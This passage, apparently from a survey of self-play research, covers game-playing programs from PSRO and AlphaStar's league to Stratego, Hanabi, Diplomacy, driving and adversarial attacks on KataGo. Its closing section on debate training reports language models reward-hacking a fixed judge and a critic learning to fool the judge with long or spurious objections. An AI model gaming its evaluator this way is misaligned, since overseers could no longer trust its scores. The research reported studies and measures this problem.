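Here q(a) is the expected score of move a against the current opponent, η is the size of the update and τ is the strength of the penalty. When τ is 0, the rule raises the probability of moves that are doing well. A positive τ makes the exponent less than 1, which pulls the probabilities towards equality.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. When a policy close to equal thirds plays itself, each update multiplies its distance from equilibrium by about

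√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + ητ)

With η at 0.1 and no penalty, the factor is 1.0017, so the policy spirals slowly outwards. Raising τ to 0.1 lowers the factor to 0.992, and the distance halves about every 84 updates. But if η rises to 1 while τ stays at 0.1, the factor is 1.05 and the policy spirals outwards again, because the penalty is too weak for updates of that size.

The random reference is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but in most games it isn't, so the penalty leaves the policy somewhere between the reference and the equilibrium. DeepMind dealt with this in DeepNash, its Stratego program, by replacing the reference with the policy that training had reached and repeating the process. Sokota and colleagues instead shrink the penalty and the updates together as training goes on.

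### Populations and the spinning top

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, deals with cycles by building a population of strategies. The program plays all its strategies against one another, calculates an equilibrium mixture from the table of results, and trains a best response to that mixture. It then adds the new strategy to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the population, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the program adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it. In a larger game, each new strategy needs its own run of reinforcement learning.

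How many strategies a population needs depends on how the game's cycles are arranged. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that level. The shape is narrow at the top because the strongest strategies differ little in what they can beat, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. Most cycles lie in between, where players have many styles that work against some opponents and fail against others.

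Czarnecki and colleagues proved that real games contain extremely long cycles. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then one can construct 2ⁿ strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. When two of these strategies meet, they identify themselves through their early moves, then play out the result the pattern assigns to them. This gives 47 such strategies in noughts and crosses, and a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go. No sensible player would use them, because they often require losing on purpose. The theorem doesn't show that cycles are most common at middling skill.

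The evidence for that comes from experiments on nine games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 strategies from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They sorted the strategies into groups by finding the equilibrium mixture, setting aside the strategies it used, and repeating with the rest. The groups in the middle of this order were the largest. The sample covers only a tiny part of each game, and search programs may not vary in the same ways as people or neural networks.

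They then simulated training with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with a strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategy in almost every real game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the test with real-world chess data and found that the necessary size did not always match the largest group.

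If the picture is right, a program that starts near the top needs fewer opponents. That would help explain why AlphaZero, with its strong search, could train against only its latest network. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs, which did not search ahead, trained against past opponents as well as current ones.

### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the area around its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. OpenAI Five controlled its heroes with five copies of one network, trained with PPO, the algorithm later used in hide-and-seek.

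Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe training the program against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. The older opponents were meant to stop it forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer met. The probability of choosing past version i was

p_i ∝ exp(q_i)

where q_i is a score for how useful that opponent still is. Each new version entered the pool with the highest score already there. When the current program beat version i, that version's score fell by 0.01/(N × p_i), where N is the number of past versions. When it lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i means that a version chosen less often loses more for each defeat, so versions that always lose fade at the same average rate. Those that can still win keep their scores and take up a growing share of the games.

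OpenAI's staff chose rewards for events such as collecting resources, in addition to the reward for winning, and subtracted the other team's reward to keep the game zero-sum. In a smaller test with a reward based only on winning or losing, the program still learned to beat a scripted opponent, but needed much more training.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and excluding them it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games.

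All these games, including the win over the world champions, used a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units. Scripts bought its items and handled the courier that delivers them. The program also read the state of the game as data, whereas people have to look around the map. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than a typical person's 250.

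Training took ten months, during which the developers kept changing the program and the game. They later trained a second version from scratch with the final settings. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the first.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, most of which are out of sight. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units. Some strategies form cycles in which each beats the next, and a new strategy may need thousands of correct decisions to succeed. For instance, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft.

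DeepMind therefore started AlphaStar from human games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This imitating version was already better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept AlphaStar's choices close to those of the imitating version, and its main agents sometimes received extra reward for following a build order or choice of units from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues found this human data critical to AlphaStar's performance.

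AlphaStar then trained in a league of 12 learning agents, four for each race. The league periodically saved a fixed copy of a learning agent as a new opponent, and by the end it contained almost 900 players. The learning agents differed in which opponents they played and when they restarted training.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all past players | Never |
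| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | After each saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after each saved copy |

Main agents are meant to play people. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents, even if its strategy would fail against anyone else. When it rarely wins, it practises against older versions of them. A copy of it is saved once it wins more than 70% of games against all three main agents, or when its time runs out. League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. The main agents have to learn to beat the saved exploiters, which makes them harder to beat and their remaining weaknesses harder to find.

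About 35% of a main agent's games are ordinary self-play and 50% are against past players. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat, or more self-play if there are none. Fictitious play would choose past players equally often, but that wastes games on opponents that always lose. AlphaStar instead chooses past player B for learning agent A with probability

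f(P(A beats B)) / Σ_C f(P(A beats C))

where the sum covers all candidates C. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest. Exploiters that are losing badly use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. With p at 2, three opponents would receive these shares:

| A's win rate against the opponent | Share when favouring hard opponents | Share when favouring equal opponents |
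|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

In smaller tests, plain self-play also reached a high Elo rating, but the agents more often forgot how to beat their predecessors. In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents did better against test opponents that followed human strategies. Both results suggest that the league made the main agents more robust. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters by giving them specific goals.

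After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's official online ladder. Its three main agents, one for each race, reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with ratings above 99.8% of ranked players. The agents played the full game, with limits that a professional player had approved. They had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail and could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. The test used only four maps, and each final agent played 30 games. Because opponents didn't know whom they were playing, the ratings don't show whether people could have learned to exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

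### Superhuman play without a league

The league's complexity may not be necessary in every strategy game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) cites a large study by Rudolph and colleagues in which a well-tuned policy-gradient method with a simple regularizer matched or beat PSRO and counterfactual regret minimization on standard test games. Researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would outperform general policy-gradient methods such as PPO when information is hidden, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*.

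Straka and colleagues trained a program to play Generals.io, an online game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture a hidden enemy base. The program played only against its current version, with no human games and a reward only for winning or losing. An entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable choices, kept the policy from narrowing too early. Players with random policies almost never found each other's base, so training began with the bases a few squares apart and gradually moved them farther apart.

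After seven days of training on four GPUs, the Generals.io program was superhuman. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The version that played people used a moving average of the network's weights during training, and it consistently beat the latest network. Like the averaging in fictitious play, this smooths out sudden changes, but it produces one policy instead of a mixture of many. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II, so the program's success doesn't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without a league.

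### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving, and learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of theirs. The first to capture the opponent's flag wins. There are too many possible arrangements for the methods that worked in poker.

DeepNash learned Stratego in 2022 through regularized self-play and chose its moves without search. Zhang and colleagues report that it ranked third on Gravon, a Stratego website. It won 42 of 50 games there, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

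Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, followed in November 2025. One of its networks arranges the pieces and another moves them. Self-play starts with strong penalties and large updates, and both shrink as training continues. Reducing the penalties too quickly made the policy improve fast at first, but it then became predictable and stopped improving.

Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network, trained on the finished program's self-play games, estimates what the hidden pieces are. The program samples possible arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 turns, and averages the values of the resulting positions. It then applies one more regularized update to its policy for the current move, with a penalty for departing from the original policy. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, because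 the search found moves that worked only against Ataraxos's own way of playing.

| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
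| Record at the world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

Ataraxos's main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player in history. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received extra money for each win or draw. The series was a much harder test of exploitability than anonymous games on a website, though one person's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove there is none.

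The cost estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one of its developers' recollections, and Ataraxos had newer chips and a very fast simulator. But Ataraxos needed only about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, so its learning method was more efficient too. The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues asked for a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

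## Human partners, conventions and hidden weaknesses (2019 to 2026)

In games that reward cooperation or have more than two sides, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a good result against unfamiliar players. In the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy, researchers have trained programs that play very well with copies of themselves and badly with anyone else. The guarantee should apply in Go, which is a two-player zero-sum game, but the strongest Go programs turned out to be far from equilibrium. In 2022 researchers found a strategy that beats these programs even though it loses to amateurs.

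### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or keep right. Each scores 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the two, depending on its random starting weights, and then scores 1 every time it plays itself. Programs from separate training runs choose the same side in only half of pairings, so they average 0.5 together. A program that has learned to keep left would score 0 with human drivers in France, who keep right.

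This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium strategy for one side works against every equilibrium strategy for the other. In such a game, an opponent's mistake can only help the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In the competitive one, the program picks a branch with an expected score of 3, and its opponent's mistake gives it 7. In the cooperative one, it picks a branch with an expected score of 8, and its partner's mistake leaves them both with 1.

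The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to three players, even when the rewards still sum to zero. In a game where three players each choose left or right, suppose anyone alone on a side gives one point to each of the others. Everyone choosing left is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing right, and each player scores 0 in both. A player who learned to choose left, and keeps doing so after joining two players who choose right, loses two points in every round.

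Self-play is safer in some multiplayer games than in others. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows that it generalizes well to new opponents in games that are close to a collection of separate two-player contests. That may be why Pluribus could beat professionals at six-player poker, where players have little to gain from helping one another.

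### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to lay out cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends if they make three wrong plays. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. A player can use a hint to point out, for example, all of a partner's blue cards, but the partner has to work out why the player gave that hint.

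Hints in Hanabi are so scarce that good players attach extra meanings to them, and agents trained by self-play develop their own. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used a hint of red or yellow to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that separate runs of one algorithm reached similar scores with very different conventions.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much such conventions hurt an agent's play with unfamiliar partners. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random start. Each agent then played with the partner it had trained with and with the other 11 agents from its group.

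| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play is their remedy. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score J:

maximize J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play instead maximizes the average score when the partner's policy goes through a random relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged:

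maximize the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. During training, one player's blue may be the other's red, so a private code in which red means "play your newest card" usually fails, and the agents stop using it.

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine. This choice scores 1 with its own partner but averages about 0.11 with a stranger who chose among the nine at random. Other-play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that both players can single out.

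Card prediction, an extra task in which the agent guesses whether each of its cards is playable, helped slightly more than other-play did. It encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Other-play also leaves some codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping colours doesn't change that code. Other-play can't help on the narrow road either, because left and right are interchangeable. A driver averages 0.5 with a randomly relabelled partner whatever it does, and can do better only by finding out which side the local drivers use.

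Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the best available self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so scores with such similar agents are a poor guide to scores with people. A hand-written program from 2017 had averaged about 15 with people, so other-play roughly matched it without using any human strategy.

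People may judge a partner by more than the score. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based partners to learned ones with similar scores. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) supplies conventions so that they don't have to be invented. AI coding agents write a Hanabi program to play with partners that all follow the same written conventions, and self-play scores serve only as a check on basic competence.

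### Overcooked

In the research version of Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that network as its partner.

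Sixty people recruited online each played with the agent trained with the human model, one trained by self-play, or one trained among a population of other agents. The agent trained with the human model did best in three of the kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two in the rest.

In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while the person filled the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it would only go one way round and kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller than in tests with a simulated human.

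The imitating network may also have helped simply because its erratic play put the agent in more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since training with a population had not solved the problem, but they couldn't rule it out. If this explanation were correct, more varied training could replace human data.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues varied an agent's training partners more deliberately, using a method called fictitious co-play. They trained several agents through self-play and kept early and late versions of each, which gave them a pool of both clumsy and skilled partners. A new agent then learned to cooperate with the whole pool. It scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and people preferred it.

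A pool of simulated partners still leaves out behavior that self-play doesn't favor. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every partner in the pool therefore cooks onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners spoils it.

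*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that finds conventions that clash with one another and trains a final agent to handle them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people tried four agents. Only the agent trained with this method beat the average score with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a method that varies the environment as well as the partners.

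### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. Attacks often need support from another player's unit, and a support order works only if it matches the ally's move. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so allies have to infer each other's plans from their moves.

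In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. Like AlphaZero, DORA learns from its own searches, but each search looks for an approximate equilibrium among the players' possible orders for that turn. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against leading human players.

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent of one kind play six of another. If both kinds play equally well, the lone agent should average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot, the main rival, had learned from human games.

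| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| First DORA run | Second DORA run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA run | First DORA run | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly among copies of the other, which suggests that they had settled on different equilibria. If DORA were simply weak, SearchBot would have done well among six copies of it. The two DORA runs were also incompatible with each other, though they used the same algorithm and differed only in their random start.

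Starting self-play from a network trained on human games helped, but the policy drifted away from human play as training went on. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a penalty in force throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximizes

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is a policy that imitates people, and KL(π ‖ τ) measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from it. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy is

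π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of action a. Suppose people choose one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the agent chooses the better action 22% of the time. With λ at 0.1 it does so 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 almost always.

Diplodocus models players as differing in λ, to account for both people who follow habit and people who calculate. It uses a small λ for its own moves, which lets it play strongly while still predicting that the others will behave much as people do.

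Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The ranks below cover the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with λ sometimes much smaller | 26% | 3 |
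| BRBot | Best response to the imitating policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The tournament scores have standard errors of three to four points, too large to rank Diplodocus against BRBot or the best human players, but DORA was clearly behind. In a larger test against a mixed population of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%. This is better evidence that self-play added something beyond learning to beat an imitation of people.

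Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including private negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two main parts in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning module, trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, chooses moves for Cicero and proposes moves for the player it is addressing. A language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games then writes a message to match those moves.

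Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Self-play improved its strategy, but it learned language from people, because nothing in self-play alone would have led it to English.

### Driving

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. It outperformed earlier programs on benchmarks that included recordings of human traffic. Self-play might have been expected to do badly at this task, because driving among people resembles the narrow road example on a larger scale.

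Part of the explanation is that the designers had already settled the most important conventions. The simulator, Gigaflow, had lanes with a direction of travel, and the reward discouraged colliding, leaving the lane and running red lights, so the policy never had to choose a side of the road by trial and error.

The traffic was also varied. According to *SHRED* (2026), one Gigaflow policy controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and most of the variety came from extra inputs that changed how each agent behaved. *TerraZero* (2026) also credits random changes to the simulated environment for the policy's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Such a policy has to adapt to many kinds of driver, as an agent in fictitious co-play does with its partners.

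Some mismatches also matter less in driving. Slowing down for an unpredictable car is safe whatever its driver intends, whereas a Diplomacy support order has to match an ally's move exactly. Recorded drivers can't react to the program, so benchmarks that replay them test little of how drivers respond to each other.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an attempt to build on Gigaflow's approach, shows how much a policy's driving depends on the reward and the other traffic. Its policies were trained on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. In constructed tests, they almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions, but they fell short of Gigaflow on two benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as one would expect of policies trained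 only with copies of themselves.

Several later projects bring back human data. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving the way a model of human traffic predicts, because a policy that only maximizes its score may behave in ways people can't anticipate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also combines self-play with human data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses only self-play to teach the driving itself, and reports that the skill carries over to real-world observations after the policy's perception is lightly adapted.

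### How to beat KataGo

Partners who follow different conventions don't threaten a Go program. But self-play is guaranteed to reach equilibrium play only if it runs to completion, and no Go program has got that far. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the remaining weaknesses of KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as AlphaStar's exploiters trained against its main agents. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones.

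The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second round of training against the corrected program found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

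| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, but they show that extra search doesn't remove the weakness. At 10 million positions, a move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

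The adversary doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs beat it, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the same method to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

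### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the repaired program, the adversary began winning again, taking 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

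| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks captured a ring. A different attack led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Against the December 2023 version, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary. One new adversary trained against the winner of the arms race won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.

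The transformer result shows that convolutional networks aren't the whole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program learns about positions that it and its copies reach. If self-play doesn't lead either copy to build a ring and attack it, the network's misjudgement loses no games, and training doesn't correct it. But the defended programs had encountered many rings and still failed on new shapes, which human players handle without difficulty. More varied opponents would therefore help only if the network could learn the general rule from them.

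### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo has a superhuman Elo rating because it beats strong players and programs that play ordinary good Go. Its exploitability depends on the opponent best suited to beating it, which may play poorly against others. If both sides play each colour equally often, the value of Go is 0 on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). An adversary that wins 97% of games averages about +0.94, so KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

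Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, which forms a cycle near the top of the skill range. The spinning-top picture suggested that such cycles should become rarer as players improve. Strong programs may still beat one another in a consistent order, but that order does little to predict their results against opponents who target a specific flaw.

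Tseng and colleagues suggest trying the population methods and regularized self-play developed for games such as StarCraft and Stratego. Those methods search for weaknesses or aim directly at equilibrium, but they may still leave weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. DORA, which calculates an approximate equilibrium on every turn, beat leading human players in two-player Diplomacy. But Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit DORA, and it beat DORA's strongest version 86% of the time.

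## Language models playing games against themselves (2018 to 2026)

Cicero's self-play trained its strategy but not its language. Other researchers have trained language models directly through self-play, so the text a model writes is its move. Some train models to argue before a judge. Others use small games such as noughts and crosses, hoping the models will also get better at mathematics and science questions. Scores on those questions rise, but the largest gains come from models with no earlier training in answering questions, and these models may already have had some of the ability.

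### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to debate each other in a zero-sum game before a human judge, as a way to supervise systems whose answers people can't check unaided. Both copies see a question and state an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which copy gave the most true, useful information.

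Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the copies answer Alaska and Bali. The judge likes Bali until the first copy points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second copy replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, not weigh everything that could be said about both places. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good but can watch two copies play on from it and count the score.

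The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, if one copy gives a false count of the primes up to a million, it must also give a false count for at least one half of that range. Its opponent picks the false half, the first copy splits that in two, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If lies are always this easy to expose, honesty is the equilibrium strategy and self-play could find it. In the formal version of this argument in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff where a suitable debate procedure exists.

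The main objection to debate is that a judge may reward persuasion instead of truth. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may win whatever the opponent replies. Self-play would then teach both copies to say what the judge wants to hear. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this risk. In their experiment, two players showed a neural network six pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The network identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from the pixels the players chose. The experiment could not test the risk, because the players used tree search instead of learning and every pixel they revealed was genuine.

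### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The model first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated itself and learned to favor speeches that left the judge more confident in its side.

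The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training, although the debaters received no reward for accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to persuade the judge without facing an opponent. That model became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Most of the benefit came from reading arguments for both sides, and rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates. It was right 75% of the time when it read one argument for each side, written without seeing the other, and 68% of the time when it read an argument for only one side.

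Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate as a way to train a model using a weaker judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). One Gemini model both solved mathematics problems and criticized the solutions. The judge, a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

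Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in how the score is calculated. With a critic, accuracy peaked higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic's stabilizing effect matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

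However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but they think players in debate training will probably end up exploiting the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The objection from 2018 therefore applies to AI judges.

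How well debate works also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested models without training them to debate. A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, in line with Arnesen and colleagues' result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people use debates better than weaker models do, so experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a person.

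### When a move is a text

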